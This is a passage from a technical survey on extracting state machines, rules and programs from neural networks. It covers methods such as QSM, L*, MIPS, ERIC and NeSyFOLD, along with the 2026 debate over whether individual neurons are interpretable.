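where x is a list of numbers that stands for the symbol, U and V are tables of weights, and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. An output unit then accepts or rejects the string read so far.

One example is a network with a single hidden unit that reads strings containing only the letter a. The unit's value, h, starts at 1, and each a changes it to tanh(−3h). The network accepts the string if h is above zero after the last letter. After one, two and three letters, h is −0.9951, 0.9949 and −0.9949. Each letter flips the sign, so the network accepts exactly the strings with an even number of a's. The activations vary slightly, but only their sign matters, so a machine with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", describes the network.

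*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) presents the theorem that makes such machines a good test of extraction. Two strings belong to the same state if, whatever ending we add to both, the results are either both acceptable or both unacceptable. The empty string, written "", belongs with "aa" but not with "a", because "" is acceptable with nothing added and "a" is not. If a finite state machine can recognize a set of strings, grouping strings this way gives the smallest machine that does so, and that machine is unique apart from the names of its states. Researchers can therefore reduce an extracted machine to its smallest form and check whether it is the correct one. Lists of if-then rules are harder to compare because they have no unique shortest form.

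### Query-driven state merging

Query-driven state merging (QSM) infers a machine from a few example strings with the help of an oracle, which can be any person or program able to label a new string as acceptable or not. In the version that Dupont and colleagues published, the procedure is as follows:

1. Build a prefix tree from the acceptable examples. This is a machine with one state for each beginning of an example, and it accepts only the examples themselves.
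2. Propose merging two states. If the merged state then has two transitions for the same symbol, merge the states they lead to as well.
3. Reject the merge if the new machine accepts a string already known to be unacceptable.
4. Otherwise, ask the oracle about one or more strings that the new machine accepts and the old one did not.
5. If the oracle approves them all, keep the merge. If it rejects one, add that string to the unacceptable examples and start again.

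Suppose the examples are "" and "aa", and the one-unit network is the oracle. The prefix tree has three states in a row: state 0 for "", state 1 for "a" and state 2 for "aa". States 0 and 2 accept.

QSM first tries merging states 0 and 1. The transition between them becomes a loop, and state 2 must also be merged because state 1 had a transition to it on the same letter. This leaves a single state that accepts every string of a's. One of the newly accepted strings is "a", so QSM queries the network with it. The network rejects "a", so the merge fails.

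QSM restarts with "a" on the list of unacceptable strings, which rules out the same merge. It then tries merging states 0 and 2. In the new machine, one "a" leads from state 0 to state 1 and the next "a" leads back. This machine does not accept "a", so QSM keeps the merge, which gives the correct two-state machine.

The second merge also made the machine accept "aaaa", "aaaaaa" and infinitely many longer strings, but QSM queried none of them. QSM forms each query by taking the shortest string that leads to the earlier state and adding an ending that the tree already contains after the later state. The tree contains nothing after state 2, so the merge produced no new queries. A network that classified strings of up to three letters correctly and rejected all longer ones would have led QSM to the same machine.

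According to Dupont and colleagues, this can't happen if the examples include what they call a characteristic sample, because QSM then always returns the correct machine. Such a sample covers every state and transition of the correct machine. For each pair of states that must not be merged, it also includes an ending that is acceptable from one state and unacceptable from the other. In the example, the acceptable strings "" and "aa" and the unacceptable string "a" are enough. For strings of a's and b's with an even number of b's, Dupont and colleagues list six acceptable and three unacceptable strings. Merging reduces the 11-state tree built from these strings to two states.

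For a fixed alphabet, the number of strings in a characteristic sample grows at most with the square of the number of states, which is encouraging for larger machines. But the guarantee assumes that some finite machine describes the oracle's answers. Also, someone who doesn't know that machine can't tell whether the examples are sufficient.

Dupont and colleagues originally designed QSM to help people specify what planned software should do, with a human user as the oracle. In one of their examples, the user must say whether a controller that has started and stopped a train may start it again. In the experiments, a program with access to the correct machine answered in the user's place. For a train system with 17 states, QSM needed 87 queries when it tried merges in a fixed order, but only 10 when it began with the merges that the examples supported best.

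Dupont and colleagues also ran tests on random machines of up to about 200 states. On the largest machines, with 3% of the full set of examples, QSM classified 95% of new strings correctly, compared with 67% for the same merging strategy without queries.

A trained network can replace the human user in QSM because it can label any string. It can answer thousands of queries and always gives the same answer to the same string. Human users make mistakes, which Dupont and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. With a network answering the queries, QSM is a pedagogical method, so the machine it finds need not correspond to anything in the network's hidden state.

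### Merging by hidden state

Merrill and Tsilivis also start from a prefix tree, but their program decides on merges without consulting an oracle. It first runs the network on all the example strings and records, for every prefix, the hidden state and whether the network accepts the prefix. It then merges two states only if their labels match and their hidden states are nearly parallel. In the example with the a's, the program would not merge states 0 and 1, because their labels differ. It would merge states 0 and 2, which have the same label and almost the same activation (1 and 0.9949).

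"Nearly parallel" means that the cosine between the hidden states is above 0.99. The threshold is this strict because training tends to push tanh units towards −1 or 1. If all 100 hidden units in a network were exactly −1 or 1, two hidden states that differed in one unit would have a cosine of 0.98, so the program would merge only identical states. Merrill and Tsilivis prove that this still works if the activations are close enough to −1 and 1. They did not measure how close their networks came, but the threshold worked in practice. When they lowered it to 0.5 for a network that accepts repetitions of "ab", the program merged too many states, and the resulting machine accepted only the empty string.

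They tested the method on the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark from 1982 in which each language is a set of strings of a's and b's. They trained the networks on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols and confirmed that the networks made no errors on longer strings. They extracted machines from 300 strings of only ten symbols and compared each machine with the network on 1,000 new strings of up to 50 symbols. The table gives the average agreement over five runs with different examples, for this method and for a clustering method described below. The state counts leave out the error state, which a machine enters when it has no transition for a symbol.

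| Language | Acceptable strings | States in the smallest machine | State merging | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only a's | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Repetitions of "ab" | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | An odd number of a's must be followed by an even number of b's | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | No "aaa" anywhere | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | Even number of a's and even number of b's | 4 | 100% | 100% |
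| 6 | Numbers of a's and b's leave the same remainder when divided by 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | Some b's, then a's, then b's, then a's (any group may be empty) | 4 | 99.6% | 57.4% |

State merging found the correct machine in every run for the first six languages, and in three of five runs for the seventh. Merrill and Tsilivis count all seven languages as successes, which is reasonable as a claim about what the method can do. But the two wrong machines agreed with the network on about 99% of test strings, so their errors would probably have gone unnoticed on a task whose correct rules nobody knew.

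The size of the machines depends on the task, not the network. Each of these networks has more than 11,000 weights, but a machine with at most four states can describe its behaviour. The machines are this small partly because a final step reduces the merged machine to its smallest form. For the network that accepts repetitions of "ab", the merged machine had several redundant states before this step, because the network's hidden states for equivalent strings were not all nearly parallel. Reduction therefore gives a better summary of the network's behaviour but a less close match to its internal states.

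Longer training made extraction easier, even after the networks had stopped making errors. For language 6, Merrill and Tsilivis compared the same network after 2 and 20 passes through the training data. It was 100% accurate both times, but the program needed far fewer strings to find the correct machine after 20 passes. For the first six languages, the number of states before reduction also tended to fall as training continued. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that training gradually brings the hidden states for equivalent strings together. A purely pedagogical method could not have detected this difference, since the network's answers were correct at both stages.

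### Clustering and L*

Clustering is an older way to turn hidden states into the states of a finite state machine. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) report in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that most early work in the 1990s assumed a well-trained network's hidden states form groups, one for each state of the smallest correct machine. In the version that Merrill and Tsilivis tested, a program collects the hidden states for all prefixes of the examples and sorts them into 20 clusters, each of which becomes a state. The program decides by majority vote whether each state accepts and where each symbol leads from it, then reduces the machine to its smallest form.

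This worked as well as state merging on six languages but failed on the seventh, where it produced a one-state machine that did little better than chance. Merrill and Tsilivis don't explain the failure, but majority voting may have caused it. If a cluster contains both hidden states that the network accepts and ones it rejects, majority voting gives them all the same label. State merging avoids this because it never combines an accepting state with a rejecting one.

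L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, instead learns a machine entirely from queries. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav adapted it to recurrent networks in 2018. Like QSM, it uses queries about whether particular strings are acceptable. A second kind of query tests whether a proposed machine is right about every string, and must return a counterexample if it isn't. In the example with the a's, L* would learn that "" and "aa" are acceptable and "a" is not, and would propose the two-state machine. For the network that rejects everything longer than three letters, the second kind of query would then return "aaaa" as a counterexample. L* would add more states, whereas QSM would have stopped with the wrong machine.

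Merrill and Tsilivis report that the 2018 adaptation also extracted faithful machines for all seven Tomita languages. An oracle that can answer the question about all strings is hard to find. Dupont and colleagues left that question out of QSM because they thought no real user could answer it, and Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav answered it approximately.

One substitute, which Angluin herself proposed, is to compare the machine and the network on random strings. Like any held-out test, this comparison provides little evidence about strings that the sampling procedure rarely or never produces, such as very long ones.

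### Limits on checking every string

Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that no program can answer the question about all strings for every recurrent language model with ReLU hidden units. These networks and the state machines they are compared with give each string a probability instead of a yes or no.

The proof builds on earlier work showing that a recurrent network can imitate any computer program by storing the program's memory in the digits of its activations. In this construction, one hidden unit stays at 0 while the program is running and changes to 1 if the program stops. Marzouk and de la Higuera turn the network into a language model for strings of a's. While the hidden unit is 0, the model assigns a probability of 1/2 each to another a and to the end of the string. If the unit changes to 1, the probability of another a rises to 2/3.

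A one-state machine that always uses 1/2 agrees with this network on every string if the program never stops, and disagrees with it on some string if the program does stop. We could therefore use a general method for checking equivalence to determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. No general method can compute the distance between a network and a machine either, because a distance of zero would mean that they are equivalent.

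Marzouk and de la Higuera leave the yes-or-no version of the problem open, but their construction seems to settle it for ReLU networks. Suppose the network accepts a string whenever the special unit is 1. Then the program never stops if and only if the network is equivalent to a machine that rejects every string.

These proofs require activations with unlimited digits. On a real computer, a network with 100 hidden units stored in 32 bits each has at most 2³²⁰⁰ hidden states. It is therefore a finite state machine, and a program could in principle compare it with another machine state by state, but in practice there are far too many states.

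Checking only strings up to a maximum length is always possible, but the work can grow very quickly. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that this length-limited problem is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. The result is less severe than it sounds because they measure time against the number of digits in the maximum length. With a limit of one million, which has only seven digits, the imitated program may run for a million steps.

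They also consider the easier problem of deciding whether any string's probabilities under the two models differ by more than a chosen amount c. If each model's probabilities add up to 1, a program can list strings until they account for at least 1 − c of the total probability under both models. The remaining strings are then too unlikely for the difference to exceed c. With a length limit, this problem is at least as hard as satisfiability (described in the section on theory), and the result extends to LSTMs (a more complex kind of recurrent network) and to activations with limited precision. But the network in this proof has no memory, so the difficulty comes entirely from the state machine, which can follow many paths for the same string. Extracted machines usually allow only one path per string, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

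For the Tomita languages, we can quickly and exactly check whether an extracted machine is correct for the task by comparing it with the known correct machine, since both are finite. We are less certain whether it matches the network, because that comparison relies on test strings.

### From hidden states to Python

A state machine lists every transition separately, so it becomes long when a network has to remember numbers. For example, a network that outputs the sum of the last two integers must keep track of both. If each integer has ten possible values, the machine needs 100 states and 1,000 transitions, although one line of code can express the rule. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced a program called MIPS that looks for such short rules and writes them in Python. It has four steps:

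1. Train recurrent networks of different sizes on the task, and find the smallest one that makes no errors on the test data.
2. Rewrite the network's weights in a simpler but equivalent form, and round those within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the hidden states on many examples, and look for clusters that could represent bits or a regular grid that could represent integers.
4. Translate the hidden states into these bits or integers, tabulate how each input changes them, and search for the shortest formula that fits the table.

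The second step is possible because the coordinates of a hidden state are arbitrary. We can rotate or stretch them without changing the network's outputs if we adjust the weights to compensate. MIPS searches for an equivalent network whose weights are easy to read.

In the third step, MIPS finds integers by looking for a common spacing between a hidden unit's values. If the unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the values are 1.5k + 0.2 with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. This works even though no example produced the value for k = 3.

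One of the networks adds two binary numbers digit by digit. Its 10,000 recorded hidden states fall into four tight clusters, which Michaud and colleagues interpret as the four combinations of an output bit and a carry bit. The clusters are unlabeled, so MIPS tries all 24 ways to match them to the combinations and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Like the rules for parity in the section on theory, the correct rule is short if it can refer to a count. If s is the sum of the two input digits and the previous carry, the output is 1 when s is odd, and the new carry is 1 when s is at least 2.

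Trying every possibility quickly becomes impractical. Three bits have eight clusters and 40,320 possible assignments, and four bits have about 21 trillion.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that turn one or two lists of integers into another list. They counted a task as solved only if the Python program MIPS produced was 100% accurate, and MIPS solved 32. They had left out every task that the networks failed to learn perfectly, so in the other 30 cases MIPS failed to extract a correct program from a network that had learned the task. The choice of tasks may have helped MIPS, since they favoured tasks involving operations such as minimum, maximum and absolute value, which they expected ReLU networks to learn easily.

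They gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest language model at the time, and had it write programs from examples. It solved 30 tasks, 19 of which MIPS also solved, and neither solved another 19. This compares ways of writing programs, but shows little about how well MIPS describes networks, because GPT-4 Turbo was not given the networks. The model also dates from January 2024, and language models have since become much better at programming.

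The programs that MIPS produces match the network's mechanism more closely than a machine built only from outputs does. Their variables correspond to the network's hidden states, so the program and the network hold the same information at each position in the list. They may still compute each step differently, because the network computes its next hidden state with one to three layers of units, while MIPS selects the shortest formula that gives the same result.

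MIPS also has an advantage over most extraction methods, because it can select the network it explains. Its results therefore don't show whether it could explain a larger network trained for another purpose. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), presents MIPS more cautiously than the preprint did, as a proof of concept for small algorithmic tasks.

### Checking programs against Transformer circuits

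*Symbolic Circuit Distillation*, a small project announced online in January 2026, aims to produce Python programs from parts of Transformers. It starts from circuits, small sets of units and connections that other researchers have isolated because each set carries out one behaviour. Its developer has worked on two behaviours so far, closing quotations and tracking how deeply brackets are nested.

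The software first trains a small ReLU network to match the circuit's output on every input in a limited set, typically sequences of 5 to 10 tokens from a small vocabulary. (A token is a word, part of a word or symbol that a language model treats as one unit.) It then builds candidate programs from templates such as counters, on-off switches and small state machines. Finally, for each candidate, a solver (a program that searches for logical proofs) either proves that the candidate and the small network agree on every input in the set or finds an input on which they differ.

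The proof covers only that set of inputs. Suppose a circuit counts correctly up to ten open brackets but no higher. It would match a Python program that counts without limit on every sequence of up to ten tokens, and would first differ from it on a sequence with 11 open brackets. A proof about shorter sequences therefore can't establish whether the circuit counts without limit.

At this scale, the solver may not add much certainty either. With a vocabulary of four tokens, there are 1,048,576 sequences of length ten, few enough for a computer to run them all. The developer already has to do something like this to confirm that the small network matches the circuit on every input, and could compare the Python program with the same recorded outputs. The program is also linked to the circuit only through the small network, so even a perfect match doesn't show whether the circuit's own units work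 like a counter or a switch.

The announcement gives no success rate or program sizes. The developer acknowledges that the guarantees are bounded and that handling larger circuits and longer inputs remains an open problem. A solver would be more useful if it could work directly on the circuit and cover sets of inputs too large to list.

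## Rules from image networks and the naming of units

The networks in the previous section took symbols as input, so their rules could use the same symbols. An image network takes brightness values. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them. A rule such as "if the red value of pixel 407 is above 0.6, then truck" fails when the truck moves slightly to the left, and even when it works, a reader learns nothing about trucks from it. Researchers therefore look inside the network for conditions that stand for larger things, such as wheels or eyes. These conditions have no names, so someone has to work out what each one responds to and label it.

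The usual candidates for naming are filters, also called kernels. A filter is a group of units that share one set of weights, each looking at a different small patch of the image. Their activations form a grid, called the activation map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern appears. If the pattern moves within the image, the high values move within the grid but stay high.

### Rules over thresholded filters

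ERIC, a program that Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi introduced in 2020, extracts rules from the last convolutional layer. Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022), in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the training images through the network, and add up the values in each filter's activation map.
2. Mark the filter as on for an image if this total exceeds the filter's average over the training set, and as off otherwise.
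3. Train a decision tree to predict the network's answer from these marks.
4. Read each path through the tree as a rule.

The second step is discretisation, as in other methods, but here it also discards position. A map with a single value of 8 and a map with sixteen values of 0.5 have the same total, so the rules can't distinguish a strong response in one place from a faint response in many.

Ngan and colleagues tested the method on a network that classifies photographs of faces as male or female. The network was right on 93.0% of images and the rules on 87.3%, with a fidelity of 91.1%. No rule had more than three conditions. If all three figures refer to the same images, the rules and the network were both wrong on about 5.4% of them. The network was wrong on 7%, so the rules reproduced roughly three quarters of its mistakes. This is much better evidence of faithfulness than the DNA results,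 where MofN's rules reproduced only a minority of the network's mistakes.

However, Ngan and colleagues trained this network with a technique that pushes each class to rely on a few filters that respond rarely but strongly. They did this to make the filters easier to interpret. An ordinary network might need more rules or yield less faithful ones.

One of the extracted rules is "not QE and not DD and LC, then female". The rule is short and precise, but QE, DD and LC are arbitrary codes for filters, so readers cannot understand it until someone finds out what those filters respond to.

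### Labelling filters by overlap

In the original version of ERIC, a person looks at images that activate a filter and names the filter. Ngan and colleagues make this more systematic. They take the ten images with the highest totals for a filter, combine their activation maps and lay the result over a face to show roughly where the filter responds. This works only because all the faces look straight at the camera, so the left eye, for example, is always in about the same place.

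NeSyFOLD, published by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta in 2024, automates the labelling. Like ERIC, it turns the filters of the last convolutional layer into on-off values and learns logic rules over them. It then compares the region where each filter is active with outlines people have drawn around objects in the images. It measures the overlap by intersection over union, the area the region and the object share divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

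Suppose that in a photograph of a bedroom, a filter's active region covers 100 squares of a grid, the bed covers 120, and the two share 80. The intersection over union is 80 / (100 + 120 − 80), or about 0.57. A pillow that covers 30 squares, all inside the active region, scores 30/100 = 0.30. If other photographs give similar results, the filter is labeled "bed", and the label replaces the filter's number in a rule, giving "if there is a bed, then bedroom".

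The method can attach more than one concept to a filter, but only concepts that someone has already outlined in the images. For instance, it can label a filter "bed" only if someone has annotated the beds in the bedroom images. Ngan and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier labelling project, which could not interpret anything outside the vocabulary of its annotated data set. They add that in a specialised field such as radiology, it may not be possible to list the relevant concepts in advance.

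### Rules over image patches

Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, avoid annotation by using class names. They first train a small network on square patches, seven or eight pixels wide, and their positions. This network estimates, for example, how likely a patch near the bottom of an image is to come from a truck. They then train a second, larger model on the whole image and all the patch probabilities, and extract rules from it. Each condition in a rule refers to either the brightness of one pixel or the probability that a particular patch belongs to a particular class.

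Some of the rules are easy to follow. One rule for the handwritten digit 9 requires three patches around the loop to look like part of a 9. An 8 could also meet those conditions, so the rule includes another patch lower down to exclude 8s. A rule for 0, which uses three patches and one pixel, covers 3,362 training images and agrees with the model on all of them.

The program builds a rule for every training image, adding whichever condition raises fidelity most. It then keeps the rules that cover the most images until every training image is covered. The table gives the results for digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and photographs of happy or not happy faces (FER2013). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

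| Data set | Rules | Conditions per rule | Training images covered per rule | Reported fidelity | Test images matching no rule | Fidelity on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,825 | 3.18 | 473 | 99.05% | 2.13% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22,233 | 3.98 | 6 | 76.55% | 24.42% | 69.0% |
| FER2013 | 7,277 | 3.75 | 23 | 91.49% | 16.01% | 89.9% |

The calculation is necessary because Boutay and colleagues count every image that matches no rule as an agreement. On CIFAR-10, almost a quarter of the test images match no rule, and when a rule does apply, it disagrees with the model nearly a third of the time. On FER2013, the patch network almost always answers "not happy" and is right about 75% of the time, while the full model is right on 92.5% of images. Always answering "not happy" would therefore match the full model on between 68% and 83% of images, so the rules do contain information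 about the model.

The models for MNIST and CIFAR-10 have the same design, but the CIFAR-10 rule set is twelve times as large. The difference must come mostly from the images. MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, whereas a truck or a cat in CIFAR-10 can appear at any angle, distance or position. With only six training images per rule, many of the CIFAR-10 rules nearly amount to records of individual images. The full set has about 88,000 conditions.

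Class names can also make odd labels. One truck rule requires a patch to have a certain probability of belonging to a frog, which Boutay and colleagues suggest is due to the brown, grey and blue at the front of the truck. The patch network classifies only a third of CIFAR-10 patches correctly, so "frog" in such a rule may mean little more than a mixture of colours.

These rules link the large model's inputs to its answer and include none of its hidden units, so they do not describe a pathway through it. They also apply only to a model trained with patch probabilities, so someone with an existing image network would have to replace it before using them.

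### Readable twins

Pancerz, Kulicki and colleagues (2025), in *Readable Twins of Unreadable Models*, try to cover every layer. Their example is a small network for MNIST digits, with two convolutional layers of four filters each and a layer of 50 units before the output. They record the activations in each layer for 48,000 training images and group similar activations into clusters. Each image then becomes a sequence of cluster labels, one per layer, followed by the digit.

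They turn these sequences into a rough set flow graph, in which every cluster (or, for a convolutional layer, every combination of the filters' clusters) is a node, and an edge joins two nodes in neighbouring layers if some images pass from one to the other. Each edge has three numbers. Suppose that 1,000 images go through the network, 200 of them fall into cluster A in one layer, 300 fall into cluster B in the next, and 150 fall into both. The edge from A to B then has

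- certainty = 150/200 = 0.75, the share of A's images that go on to B;
- covering = 150/300 = 0.5, the share of B's images that came from A;
- strength = 150/1,000 = 0.15, the share of all images that take this edge.

The edge's confidence is the harmonic mean of its certainty and covering, which is 0.6 here. A search program looks for the paths whose edges have the highest combined confidence, and Pancerz and colleagues display these paths with charts showing which digits fall into each cluster. The classes in each node therefore give it a rough meaning, but the researchers leave describing the nodes in words for later work.

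The graph looks more like a map of pathways than ERIC's rules do, but it can show plausible paths that no image takes, because each edge is based on only two neighbouring layers. Suppose cluster B receives 50 images from cluster A and 50 from cluster C, and that all of those from A end as an 8 and all of those from C end as a 3. The edge from A to B has a certainty of 1 and the edge from B to 3 has a certainty of 0.5, so the path from A through B to 3 looks plausible, although no image follows it.

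The graph could also become too large. If each of the four filters in a layer has ten clusters, there are 10,000 possible combinations, and a layer with hundreds of filters would probably give almost every image its own node. Pancerz and colleagues do not report the size of their graph or how often it predicts the network's answer. The last entry in each sequence is the label attached to the training image. If that label is the true digit and not the network's answer, the final step describes the data rather than the network.

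ERIC and NeSyFOLD cover less of the network, but the conditions in their rules refer to identifiable parts of it. The rules cover the pathway from the final filters to the answer and leave out how pixels activate those filters. They are based on which filters are on when the network gives each answer, not on the weights in between. If two filters are usually on together, a rule can name either one, even if the network uses only the other. Switching each filter off and checking whether the answer changes would show which one the network uses, and the same test would show whether a cluster in a flow graph matters.

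### How a faithful rule can mislead

A wrong label does not lower fidelity, because the program calculates fidelity from the filters' activations. Shuffling all the labels in a NeSyFOLD rule set would not change its fidelity.

In the bedroom example, the filter might respond to pillows rather than beds. The last layer's grid is coarse, so a filter's active region often spreads beyond the thing it detects. Intersection over union favours objects about as large as that region, so the filter gets the label "bed" either way. The difference appears only in unusual pictures. For example, a reader of the rule "if there is a bed, then bedroom" would expect the network to recognise a bare mattress, but a filter that responds to pillows would miss it.

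The mistake is more serious if the filter responds to something that nobody annotated. Ngan and colleagues also trained networks on chest X-rays, with the COVID-19 images from one collection and the healthy ones from another, and they acknowledge that the collections may differ in image quality. If a filter picked up such a difference, a labelling program with labels only for parts of the body would name whatever lay beneath the active region, perhaps "lower left lung", and the rule would read like a medical finding. Ngan and colleagues hope that inspecting the rules will expose cases like this, but that requires a label for what the filter actually responds to.

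One way to test the labels is to replace each filter's on-off value with a person's judgement of whether the labelled object is in the picture, and then measure how often the rules still match the network. A large drop from the ordinary fidelity score would mean that the labels are poor, however good the rules are.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

A polysemantic unit may have no single label that fits. The best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

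Suppose a filter is on for 100 of 1,000 test images, 90 showing car fronts and 10 showing cat faces, and the network outputs "vehicle" exactly when the filter is on. The rule "if the filter is on, then vehicle" has 100% fidelity. If the filter is labeled "car front", the rule becomes "if the image shows a car front, then vehicle". A person applying this rule by eye would still predict the network's output for 99% of images, but would miss that the network classifies all ten cats as vehicles, which are the mistakes someone would most want the rule to reveal.

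A common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents each concept with a combination of units. As Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains, a network with 1,000 units could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each unit stood for one, and networks seem to need many more. For example, two units can represent three concepts if dogs give the activations (1, 0), cars (0, 1) and flowers (0.7, 0.7). A later layer can tell the three apart, although the first unit responds to both dogs and flowers. This works only if the concepts rarely appear together, because a picture with a dog and a car gives (1, 1), which resembles a strong response to a flower. Hundreds of units allow very many combinations that hardly interfere with one another.

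If superposition is what makes units polysemantic, a label belongs to a combination of units rather than to a single one. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that polysemantic units were a major obstacle for the researchers who first tried to trace circuits in that network. Many of them turned to learned sparse features, which a second model extracts from the activations. The next section covers these features.

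A unit can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the network has enough units for its concepts but doesn't align each concept with a single unit. For example, if dogs produce activations of (0.7, 0.7) in two units and cars produce (0.7, −0.7), both units respond to both concepts, even though there are as many units as concepts. A polysemantic unit is therefore weak evidence of superposition.

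According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore found strong superposition in language models of up to 70 billion parameters. They measured the vectors that represent tokens at the output, where tens of thousands of tokens share a few thousand dimensions and have to overlap. We cannot infer from this whether individual units in the middle of the network have one meaning or several.

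### Cammarata's case for readable units

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence. He proposed, as a working hypothesis, that most units have one main job and that researchers can study them directly. The argument attracted attention partly because he had helped to discover the cat-and-car unit and to popularise superposition as the explanation.

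He now thinks that the unit detects a V shape, which cat faces and car fronts share. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The new label is more useful than "cats and cars" because it lets readers predict how the unit will respond to pictures of other things. It would also repair the faulty rule in the example above, because a reader would then expect the network to confuse some cats with vehicles.

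Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things too. One unit in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Although these meanings share a history, a label would have to list all three, because readers couldn't guess the third from the first.

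He also revisits the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog units for later units to read back out. He reports that no later unit reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. When he retrained InceptionV1 with newer design improvements but the same size and training data, he judged 99% to 100% of the units in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. If others confirm this, the difficulty of naming units would depend heavily on a network's design.

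His figures for language models are preliminary. He counts "neuron poles", the positive and negative sides of a unit's activation, separately because the two sides can respond to different things. In Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. For GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 units, Hindustan Times reports his estimate as about 70% of a random sample of 500, compared with 1.7% in a project he led in 2023.

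A sample of 500 is enough to estimate a share of 70% to within about four percentage points. The uncertainty comes from the standard for "one main job". Cammarata says the share depends on how many weak activations count and how broadly one defines a single thing. A unit for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He warns against treating the score as precise. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, and that the two figures describe different models.

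Even at face value, the Qwen figures are less encouraging for pathways than for single units. If 90% of poles have one main job and a pathway uses ten chosen at random, all ten have one main job in only about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰). If we instead count every pole that Cammarata considers understood, about 97%, the chance that all ten qualify rises to about 74%.

### The objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning unit too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata counts related meanings, such as those of the "do it yourself" unit, as one job, which is reasonable if the question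 is why they share a unit. But someone writing a condition in a rule needs to know every input that turns the unit on, related or not. This matters most for conditions with "not", such as "not QE" in the face rule, because any activation the label leaves out makes the condition false without the reader knowing.

Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that understanding part of what a unit does can't guarantee a complete picture. A unit for pointed objects might play a part in a dangerous plan only when it is active together with a unit for socks. The example is fanciful, but the point is sound and applies to symbolic summaries. Their rules state what combinations of units do, and labels supply only the vocabulary for those rules. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of units, so even after naming every unit, researchers would still have to search for the rules.

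*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports harsher views. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, since Hilton's is about how much of the computation people can explain and Cammarata's is about how many units they could describe if they looked.

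### The technical paper

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the promised companion paper, appeared on 10 November 2026, with Cammarata among its authors. They study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that runs only some of its groups of units for each token, so their results don't directly check the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B. Their main claim is also more modest. They sort each unit's activity into "modes" according to which other units drive it and which use its output, and find that most units have either one mode or one that matters far more than the rest. They accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

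Silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's selectively used groups raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, which partly answers the worry about weak activations. On average, the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations, which labels fit best. A weak activation could still decide the answer on rare inputs without changing the average much.

The paper also tests the labels, which the essay did not do in its figures. AI agents wrote a description of each unit, and another model used the description to tell passages that activate the unit from random text, with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because a description can be too broad or incomplete and still pass. For example, one unit in the appendix responds mainly to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would separate most of its passages from random text but miss the ones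 about tornadoes.

A harder test replaced a unit's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored after switching the unit off, so the descriptions capture much of what a unit contributes but miss a substantial part. The agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated units more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. This is good evidence that a description matches something the unit responds to, although other things may also activate it.

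All these descriptions begin with what activates a unit. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what units add to a language model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" for both a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look like an arbitrary mixture of computing and religion, and an existing automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. Labels based on overlap with annotated objects could go wrong in the same way, because they record where a filter responds but not how the rest of the network uses the response.

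## Symbolic descriptions of language models

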